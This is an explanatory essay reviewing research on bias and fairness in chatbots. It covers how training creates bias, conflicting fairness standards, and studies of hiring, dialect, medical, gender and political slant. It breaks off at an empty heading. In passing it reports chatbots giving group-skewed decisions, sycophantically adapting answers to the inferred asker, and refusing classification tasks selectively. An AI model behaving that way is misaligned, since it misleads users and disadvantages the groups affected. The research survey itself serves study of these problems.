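# Bias and Fairness in Chatbots: Dataset Documentation and Cited Answers as Remedies

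## How chatbots are built and what bias and fairness mean

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. One of the first, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in 1966, looked for keywords in the user's sentence and used fixed rules to rearrange them into a reply. ChatGPT and its competitors instead run on a large language model, a statistical model with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that produces text one small piece at a time. In *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) rated bias as low in rule-based chatbots, because their makers write every reply in advance, and high in language-model chatbots, because they generate replies that nobody has written beforehand. Microsoft had already run into this problem in 2016, when its chatbot Tay learned from conversations with Twitter users, turned abusive within a day, and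 had to be shut down.

A chatbot is biased when its output differs systematically by group, viewpoint or language in ways the task does not justify. Bias can enter at any stage, from collecting text to producing the answer.

### From web pages to an answer

Developers begin by collecting text from web pages, books, forums, academic papers and computer code. This text is already unbalanced. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that men may be overrepresented in texts about leadership and science and women in texts about caregiving, that Western sources reflect Western norms, and that old books reflect the attitudes of their time. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), openly published training datasets often contain too little African American Language and misrepresent what they do contain.

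Developers then filter the collection, to get rid of text that is hateful, pornographic or just badly written. Some filters are blocklists, which drop anything containing a listed word. Others are classifiers, small models that score each text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters over English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also caught 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, where the two classifiers caught 8.1% and 0.4%. So a good deal hangs on which filter a developer happens to pick. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. (Two linguistics students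 are a small jury, and the sample leaned towards disputed cases, so that figure may not hold for filtered text at large.)

In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from this very large collection. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This procedure does not distinguish facts about the world from habits of speech. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from translation. In one English-German collection, the masculine "der Ingenieur" was 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin", so a system that chooses the more probable word will use the masculine form. Text is also split into tokens unevenly. Guo and colleagues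 cite work showing that the same content can take far more tokens in one language than in another, and that common methods break rare names into fragments.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied when language models pick up stereotypes. They tested more than 780 saved snapshots of small open models on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each snapshot assigned a higher probability. In a model with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall score then stayed roughly level to the end.

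A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. **Post-training** turns it into a chatbot, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, raters (people or other models) compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Raters' own views affect which answers they prefer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that training aims at, and that clients and project managers often decide which values the annotators should apply. Ordinary users' ratings have a similar weakness because, as Xue and colleagues warn, people tend to like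 answers that flatter their prejudices.

The evidence so far suggests that post-training can install a disposition that its data reward, but removing one that is already there may be harder. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports on a preference for harmless options, which is a disposition but not a social bias. In one open model, this preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at preference training. A sister model, whose preference data ranked reasoning instead of conduct, never acquired it. In Yahia and colleagues' models, stereotypes mostly survived post-training, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports much the same for cognitive biases, the reasoning errors familiar from psychology.

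Then a company puts the chatbot into a product and writes a **system prompt**, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally does not see. *Position is Power* (2025) found that demographic details in the system prompt led to more biased descriptions of people than the same details in the user's message, in every model tested. Placing the details in the system prompt could also push rankings in resource-allocation tasks further from the baseline. An outsider who cannot read the system prompt will have trouble tracing either effect to its source.

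Finally, many chatbots use **retrieval**, in which a search system fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but the answer now also depends on what the search returns. A search for "successful leaders" may return mostly documents about men. A search engine shows a list of links, but a chatbot condenses the documents, and Xue and colleagues observe that the reader never sees what it leaves out.

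Checking each component of a chatbot separately is also not enough to show that the whole system is fair. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) stress that fairness does not compose, meaning that two components can each meet a fairness standard but violate it when a developer combines them.

### Bias and the two kinds of harm

Some definitions of bias include an assumption about its cause. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, for instance, defines biases as deviations that reflect disparities, stereotypes or inaccuracies in the training data. The experiments with system prompts show why it is better to leave the cause open.

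The words "that the task does not justify" matter because some differences in treatment are justified. Pregnancy is a good reason for a chatbot to give a patient different advice about a drug, but a patient's surname is not a good reason to change its advice on a sprained ankle. Many real cases fall between these two, and people will disagree about them.

Researchers commonly divide the harms of bias into two kinds. **Representational harm** comes from how a group is portrayed. In their review, Guo and colleagues repeat an example in which a language model responds to the statement "they are Chinese" by saying that they are not very good at English. The reply demeans a whole nationality, and a popular chatbot can repeat it to millions of people. **Allocative harm** occurs when a group is denied a good such as a job, a loan or care. The same review cites a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues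 in which GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, was less likely to recommend expensive diagnostic procedures for Black patients, so a clinic that followed its advice would leave some of them without a scan.

Xue and colleagues describe allocative harm as quick, limited in range and easy to measure, and representational harm as slow, wide-ranging and elusive. That seems roughly right for a researcher with a thousand test cases, but less so for the people affected, since a rejected applicant sees one rejection and not the pattern. The two kinds of harm also overlap. Guo and colleagues report that five speech recognition systems make more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. The poorer service is insulting in itself, and it can also deprive someone of an opportunity.

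### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Fairness would be simpler if it were just the absence of bias, but there are several standards of fairness, and they can conflict.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer asks a chatbot to shortlist everyone with at least five years' experience. Sixty of the men and forty of the women have it. The chatbot applies the rule without error, so a man and a woman with the same record get the same answer, which is *equal treatment*. But 60% of the men and only 40% of the women are shortlisted, so the result fails the standard of *equal outcomes*, which requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the technical name for this standard, demographic parity. The employer could close the gap by also shortlisting twenty women with four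 years' experience, but men with four years' experience would still be rejected, which violates equal treatment.

American employment law recognizes both ideas. Under the four-fifths rule, described in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 40 to 60, or 67%, which fails. The employer can still defend the gap by showing that the job really requires five years' experience. If it doesn't, dropping the requirement for everyone might narrow the gap without treating the members of any matched pair differently, so the two ideas don't always conflict. They often do, though. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes a recurring point in the literature, that repairing unequal outcomes often takes rules that depend on group membership. Equal outcomes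 also don't prove equal treatment, since opposite effects can cancel out, as they did in 6 of the 120 résumé-scoring cases examined in *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026).

Standards based on accuracy collide as well. Let the chatbot now misread some résumés, so that in both groups it shortlists 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. These equal error rates satisfy a standard called equalized odds. The shortlist then holds:

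- 48 qualified and 8 unqualified men, so a shortlisted man is qualified with a probability of 48/56, or 86%;
- 32 qualified and 12 unqualified women, so a shortlisted woman is qualified with a probability of 32/44, or 73%.

Being on the list is therefore weaker evidence about a woman than about a man, which violates calibration, another reasonable standard. Ferrara describes proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, by Chouldechova that equalized odds and calibration cannot both hold when the underlying rates differ between groups, except in highly restrictive cases such as perfect prediction. A better chatbot would therefore still have this problem as long as it made mistakes.

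A hiring tool has one task and a known pool of applicants. A general-purpose chatbot has neither, and Anthis and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot be fair *in general*. A lender should ignore gender, but a chatbot helping with an email about a quarrel at work may need to know it. Deleting such details from the training text would ruin it, and models can often infer a writer's age, location and gender anyway. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof. It still allows people to judge a chatbot in a particular use, against a standard that somebody has chosen and can defend.

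### The counterfactual test

The most direct check on equal treatment is the **counterfactual test**. The tester gives the model two inputs that differ only in a cue of identity, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated religion, and compares the outputs. Xue and colleagues suggest switching the gender of a job applicant to see whether the chatbot's advice changes. One pair proves little, because chatbots produce somewhat different text each time, so testers run many pairs and compare averages. In the notation of *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the model *f* is fair between groups A and B on a measure *S* when

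E[*S*(*f*(X_A))] = E[*S*(*f*(X_B))]

Here X_A and X_B are the inputs relating to each group, *S* turns a response into a number, such as a suitability score or a hostility rating, and E is the average. If the inputs differ only in the cue, a difference between the two sides comes from the cue.

The test is appealing in large part because it needs no access to the training data or the parameters. However, its results can depend on wording. Guo and colleagues cite a study of applicants' names in which acceptance rates shifted with the phrasing of the question. Names are also an imprecise cue, since first names go in and out of fashion and so hint at age as well as gender.

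Anthis and colleagues object that swapping the name on a résumé does not fully test counterfactual fairness. Strictly defined, counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Had an applicant been born a man, the schools, jobs and gaps on the résumé might also have been different, but swapping the name leaves them unchanged. The test can therefore detect a model whose decisions change with the name, but it cannot show that the qualifications were a fair basis for the decision.

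### Slanted answers and false ones

Bias is a different fault from unreliability. A **hallucination** is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Its fluency makes it dangerous because, as Xue and colleagues complain, chatbots can sound equally confident when they are right and when they are wrong.

Bias and falsehood are different faults, and a chatbot's answer can have one without the other. Asked for five successful leaders, a chatbot might name five real people with real achievements, all of them men, which would be true but biased. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images that were even-handed but false when it drew soldiers and politicians from American and European history in a mixture of races and genders. In the settings users had asked for, the real ones were almost exclusively men of European descent. Checking one answer against a good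 encyclopedia may be enough to expose a falsehood, but bias often shows only across many answers. A chatbot can also have both faults, for example if it invents facts more often in one language than in another.

### Two remedies and a rival

The first remedy is for developers to publish datasheets or similar records that describe a model's training data, including where it came from and what it leaves out, so that others can foresee the model's faults. The second is for chatbots to cite sources so that readers can check their answers. The rival view is that developers and auditors should test a chatbot's behavior and correct it directly, whatever data the model was trained on.

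Much of the disagreement is about facts. Documentation can help only if the data predict the finished chatbot's biases, even after post-training, and if developers disclose enough for someone to act on. Citations can help only if the cited page supports the sentence it is attached to, the sources do not add a slant of their own, and either the answers become more accurate or readers open the links. Supporters of correction, the rival remedy, also need to show that it removes a bias and does not merely hide it from existing tests.

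## Documented differences in how chatbots treat groups of people

Hiring is the best-studied case, partly because economists already had a method for it, the correspondence experiment. Researchers answer job advertisements with pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name, and count the callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. With a chatbot in the employer's place, researchers can run the experiment tens of thousands of times. Bias in hiring software is also a legal issue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

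### A hiring bias that changed direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The model read one profile at a time, in the role of a hiring manager, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

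GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the group from 2023, favored White-coded names. Most pairs contribute nothing to this result, because both candidates got the same answer. In 953 pairs, however, the model said yes only to the White-coded name, and in 443 pairs it said yes only to the Black-coded one. The callback gap is the difference between these counts, divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

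If the names made no systematic difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should fall on each side. A result as lopsided as 953 to 443 would almost never happen by chance.

Whether 2.12 points is a large gap depends on how many candidates are accepted. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of them, while human employers in the 2004 experiment called back fewer than 10% of either group. Accepting nearly everyone leaves little room for a gap in acceptance rates, so the rejection rates are more informative. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10% of the Black-coded candidates and 8% of the White-coded ones, making the rejection rate about a quarter higher for Black-coded candidates.

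None of the thirteen later models favored White-coded names. Seven clearly favored Black-coded names, by 0.61 to 3.01 percentage points. Two more leaned slightly the same way, but their gaps were not statistically significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested, and four showed no detectable gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women. The table shows half of the models, with gaps in percentage points and brackets around those statistically indistinguishable from zero.

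| Model | Released | Candidates called back (race test) | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
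| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The preference for women appears in Japanese résumés as well as American ones. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, rewrote 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, attached twelve pairs of male and female Japanese names, and had five models score them in Japanese on a ten-point scale. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and too small to be statistically reliable in Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the name from the prompt nearly eliminated the preference, but telling the models to ignore gender did little to reduce it.

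Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training changed the direction of the gap. They think the 2023 model still reproduced a pattern from its pretraining text, and that developers then trained later models away from it, at first overcorrecting. This is plausible, and it fits the results for OpenAI's models, which went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and about zero in 2026. But the study did not compare any model before and after post-training, so it cannot confirm the cause. Release date doesn't fully explain the differences either, because two Llama models from the same half-year differ sharply. The small one has the largest pro-Black gap of all the models, and the large one has no gap.

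The study has other limits. "Reversal" rests on a single 2023 model. Yes-or-no answers can miss differences that a score or a ranking would show. Gao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, which many users would leave on. A model with no average gap may still be influenced by the name. GPT-oss-120b shows no racial gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12%, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Those decisions split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. Some of them may be noise, since hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting. Still, an applicant has a complaint if the model rejects them under one name but would have accepted them under another, even when the average gap is zero.

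### Higher salaries for men with the same résumé

In November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills identical. Five mostly older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average.

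Both findings can be true, because one concerns callbacks and the other salary estimates, and an employer could invite women more often but offer them less. The studies also differed in method. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues also changed the honorific and pronouns and added the kind of wording that people tend to use about men and women. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

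To separate the effects of name and wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired some male names with the female-coded wording and some female names with the male-coded wording. They tested only four models, because GPT-3.5 had been retired by then. The male-coded wording raised the salary by 1.0% to 2.9% in all four models, in both the ordinary recruiter and senior expert roles. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised it in three models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where this second effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

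The results for the two models that clearly appear in both studies are more consistent than the headlines suggest. GPT-3.5 favored men in both. GPT-4o-mini favored women for callbacks, and in the salary experiment it gave men no detectable advantage for their names alone but gave higher salaries for male-coded wording. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile. Its 2025 version called women back more often, but the version in the salary study gave male names about $1,200 more when the wording was the same. Unless the two releases differ a good deal, the direction of DeepSeek's bias depends on the task.

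Paying more for "technical lead" than for "people manager" may not be a bias, since a recruiter might take these phrases as real information about the job. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wording can be read that way. But if applicants and their referees describe the same work in warmer terms when a woman did it, a model that bases pay on those terms will turn the difference in wording into a difference in pay. The counterfactual test cannot show which reading is right.

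The sums are modest. For comparison, Keita and colleagues cite a European rule that requires an employer to review its salaries if it has an unexplained pay gap of 5%. But the gap has the same sign in every model, so it would not average out even if employers used different chatbots. The study's racial comparisons were much less consistent. They are also harder to interpret, because when the researchers asked four models which group each version represented, the models labeled only 8% of the White versions as White.

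### Hidden bias in reactions to dialect

Developers can train a model to be careful around obvious cues such as a name or a pronoun. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people show when they answer direct questions about a group, from implicit bias, which appears in judgments that are ostensibly about something else. For chatbots, the two terms describe two kinds of test and don't imply that the model has secret opinions.

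The best-known study of covert bias concerns African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners judge speakers' character from recordings in two dialects. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standardized American English, without mentioning race, and examined what the models predicted about the writers. In one pair, the texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

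For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys published in 1933 and 1951. When asked about African Americans directly, the models gave far more favorable adjectives. The difference was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback, where every leading adjective was positive under the direct question and negative under the dialect test. The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in the dialect. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes to the same degree, so a general bias against nonstandard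 writing did not explain the results.

These models are now old, but the effect mostly persists in newer ones. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports on nineteen models used to label texts. All nineteen rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically reliable in fourteen of them. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, reliably so in eleven. Most of these shifts were modest, although Llama 4 Maverick came close to reversing some professional evaluations. A much smaller test, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), found little difference in which jobs three compact models assigned or in how likely they rated the speaker to get into trouble. The models still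 inferred limited schooling and a working-class background from the dialect. With about fifteen answers per dialect on each question, the test could have missed all but large differences, so it is weak evidence against the larger study.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a standard English version that had the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the dialect versions less favorably when they saw each tweet separately, and even less favorably when they saw both versions together.

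Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias stronger. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, whose models became more favorable when race was mentioned explicitly. The two conditions differ somewhat, though, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers may well have trained models to speak respectfully of African Americans without addressing bias against the dialect.

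Post-training could worsen these differences. Reward models learn from raters' choices to score a chatbot's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which these models tended to give lower scores to text in African American Language. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even if no rater mentioned race.

### Models that pass the explicit tests

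In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden bias across 21 stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard tests. When a question asked which of two people had done something and the text gave no way of knowing, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

They then adapted a psychological instrument, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People tend to be faster when the pairing fits a stereotype. A chatbot has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels beside each. The score is

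bias = (share of group A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 had to label fourteen school subjects "girl" or "boy" and gave seven to each. Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences or mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it wrote "black" beside all eight unpleasant words and "white" beside all eight pleasant ones, which scores 1. Across eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared.

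One obvious objection is that the task leaves no room for a neutral answer. A model that has to write "girl" or "boy" beside "physics" has little to go on except how often those words appear together in its training text, and it is following the user's instructions. Partly for this reason, Bai and colleagues added a decision task. The model invented profiles of, say, a young couple named Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The average model again followed the stereotype, though less strongly. In GPT-4, a one-unit rise in the association score was associated with odds about 2.7 times as high of a decision against the disadvantaged group. That link is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt and its word list may have influenced its decisions. Bai and colleagues also point out that the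 decisions closely copied the content of the word lists.

Their most useful finding may be that much of the bias went away when they asked about one person at a time instead of asking for a comparison. Asked this way, GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time and women studying the humanities 100% of the time. Kondapally and colleagues' tweets show the same pattern with newer models. Gao and colleagues had their models judge each résumé alone, so their audit may not show what happens when a recruiter pastes in ten résumés and asks for the best three.

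### Reasoning before the answer

The models Bai and colleagues tested answered immediately, but many newer ones first write out a chain of reasoning, which sometimes reduces implicit bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning reasoning on reduced this bias by as much as 91% in some settings, though the effect varied between models and kinds of stereotype.

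In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens that models wrote before answering, much as psychologists measure reaction times. They told each model to follow a rule, such as always classing men with career and women with family, and then asked it to classify a name like Steve. They also tested the reverse rule. Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) wrote more in most of the tests when the rule went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the increase averaged 53%.

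Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse on race and gender, writing more when the rule agreed with the stereotype. It often recognized the test, mentioning the Implicit Association Test by its initials in about 16% of its reasoning. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted a stereotype, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched one.

By the definition of bias used here, which concerns output, token counts are a warning sign at most. Longer reasoning may just reflect an unfamiliar pairing. All five models also wrote more when they had to class insects as pleasant and flowers as unpleasant, and the usual association there harms no one. Extra length also doesn't make an answer unfair, because a model can take longer to sort Steve under "family" and still do it. The refusals are a more direct concern, since a user would notice them.

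### Medical advice

Medical bias may not always mean less care, as it did in the earlier finding that GPT-4 recommended fewer expensive diagnostic procedures for Black patients. In a much larger test, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented (*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*). Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details, one without a social label and 31 with a label such as Black, homeless, high-income or gay.

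The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often as the physicians in the study considered appropriate. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labeled as high-income, while often recommending basic tests or no tests for poorer patients.

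More care can therefore also be a form of bias. A psychiatric referral for someone who came in with abdominal pain takes time, may delay the right treatment and gives the patient an idea of how the clinic sees them. However, an explicit label at the top of a case is an unusually strong cue, and real notes may mention such details only in passing. It is also harder in medicine than in hiring to say which differences the task justifies. Homelessness, for instance, affects whether a patient can be discharged safely, but it's difficult to see how income affects whether a scan is medically necessary.

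### Harsher judgments of men

First-person fairness concerns how a chatbot treats the user it is talking to, including when it advises them about their own behavior. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested this with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user confesses to bad conduct and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and has spent the money set aside for winter feed on something else. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

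Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, were harsher toward male users than female users. In scenarios about couples, they blamed the user entirely about 23 percentage points more often when the user was male. GPT-5.4 did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. Answers to men also contained about three more punitive words on average, with less sympathy and less explanation of why the user might have acted as they did.

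In the couples' scenarios, changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man, so the result could come from severity toward men, protectiveness toward women, or both. Another set of scenarios, about colleagues and strangers, avoids this problem by leaving the other person's gender unstated. There the gap in full blame fell to about 6 points and the severity ratings hardly differed, which suggests that the user's own gender matters but is not the main factor. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, an article in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes an October 2026 preprint that varied both genders separately in 11,270 disputes from Reddit. According to the article, being a woman lowered a person's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, while having a woman on the other side multiplied those odds by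 2.7 to 9.2. If those figures hold, protectiveness toward women explains much of the gap in the couples' scenarios.

Differences in physical danger could justify some of this disparity, but the results only partly fit that explanation. A man who shoves his partner is on average more dangerous than a woman who does, so an adviser could reasonably react more strongly to him. The gap in punitive words was largest for minor violence. However, the gap in full blame was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26 points, where physical strength is irrelevant.

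Measuring tone is also less certain than counting callbacks. Si and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models under test, to count punitive words and judge blame. They repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, which agreed on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of comparisons. Three human readers who did not know the user's gender agreed with the automatic scores in roughly 76% to 83% of cases. These checks support the direction of the effect, but not its exact size. In a side test on versions of Qwen, reasoning before answering did not reliably narrow the gap, so the improvement from reasoning on association tests does not extend to every kind of bias.

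### What the findings share, and why one score misleads

In all of these studies, an identity cue changed most models' average answers even though the facts of the case stayed the same. The effect is usually a few percent for names on résumés, but it can be much larger when the cue is a medical label or a partner in a quarrel. The evidence is limited because the studies simulate decisions rather than observe real ones, most use English and American groups, and none covers models newer than the first half of 2026.

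The direction of the bias varies. Old stereotypes predict the results on dialect, word associations and salaries quite well, but not those on recent callback decisions, and in the beekeeping dispute the man gets the worse treatment. No one of these results is enough to conclude that chatbots are prejudiced against women, or that they now discriminate in women's favor.

Even for a single model, such as GPT-4o-mini, results from different tests are hard to combine into one measure of bias. GPT-4o-mini called back Black-coded names slightly more often than White-coded ones, and women more often than men. It estimated higher salaries for the male versions of the same résumés. Kondapally and colleagues found that it was also one of three models that gave worse ratings to tweets in African American English. These results are in percentage points, dollars and ratings from 1 to 5. Combining them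 would require deciding how many lost interviews equal a thousand dollars of salary, and a formula would only hide that decision. If the differences were added with their signs, some would cancel, and the model would look fairer than it is to the people it disadvantages in a particular task.

Opposite biases can cancel out even within one test. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models with multiple-choice questions about people who differed in two respects at once. When the text contained the answer and the people differed in race and social class, the models were more accurate if the right answer confirmed a stereotype. When the people differed in race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer contradicted one. Averaging the two results would give a bias score closer to zero than either. When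 the text didn't contain the answer, the models mostly declined to choose, which was correct but left very few answers for calculating a bias score. A model can therefore score very well on such questions and still treat people differently when it has to choose an answer, as GPT-4 did in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

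## Documented slant on politics, governments and languages

A hiring test can check whether a chatbot gives the same answer for two applicants with the same record, but political questions rarely come in matched pairs. A chatbot describing a tax cut has to decide what to mention first, which words to use and how much space to give each side, and people who disagree about the tax cut will also disagree about those choices. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that because political neutrality has no good definition, political bias can't have one either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

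A chatbot could be called neutral if it takes positions halfway between the parties, matches average public opinion, helps both sides equally well, or avoids saying what should be done. These standards often conflict. The midpoint between two American parties would make little sense as a neutral position in Denmark, and average public opinion can be wrong about a fact. Every measure of slant relies on one of these standards, usually implicitly.

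### Questionnaires and word counts

Researchers often test models for political slant by asking them the questions that pollsters ask people. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes one such test, OpinionQA, which compared nine models with the American public, and with 60 groups within it, on nearly 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Questionnaires typically place leading models on the political left. However, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that this result partly reflects sycophancy, in which models adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that answers to environmental questions also shifted toward the user's stated ideology. Questionnaires also provide little evidence about slant in the prose that most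 users actually read.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) measured slant in prose instead, by counting two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more than their opponents do. Chatbots leaned toward the Democratic phrases, and pretrained models did so much less, which suggests that post-training adds to the slant. One problem is that a Democratic phrase such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than a Republican one such as "balanced budget". As a check, the study applied the method to 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. The method can therefore rank texts from left to right, but this check doesn't establish where the neutral point lies.

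Models can show almost no political slant when the task is more constrained. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, then compared the summaries with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini leaned slightly further right than the other three models, but by no more than 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

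### Requests from opposite sides

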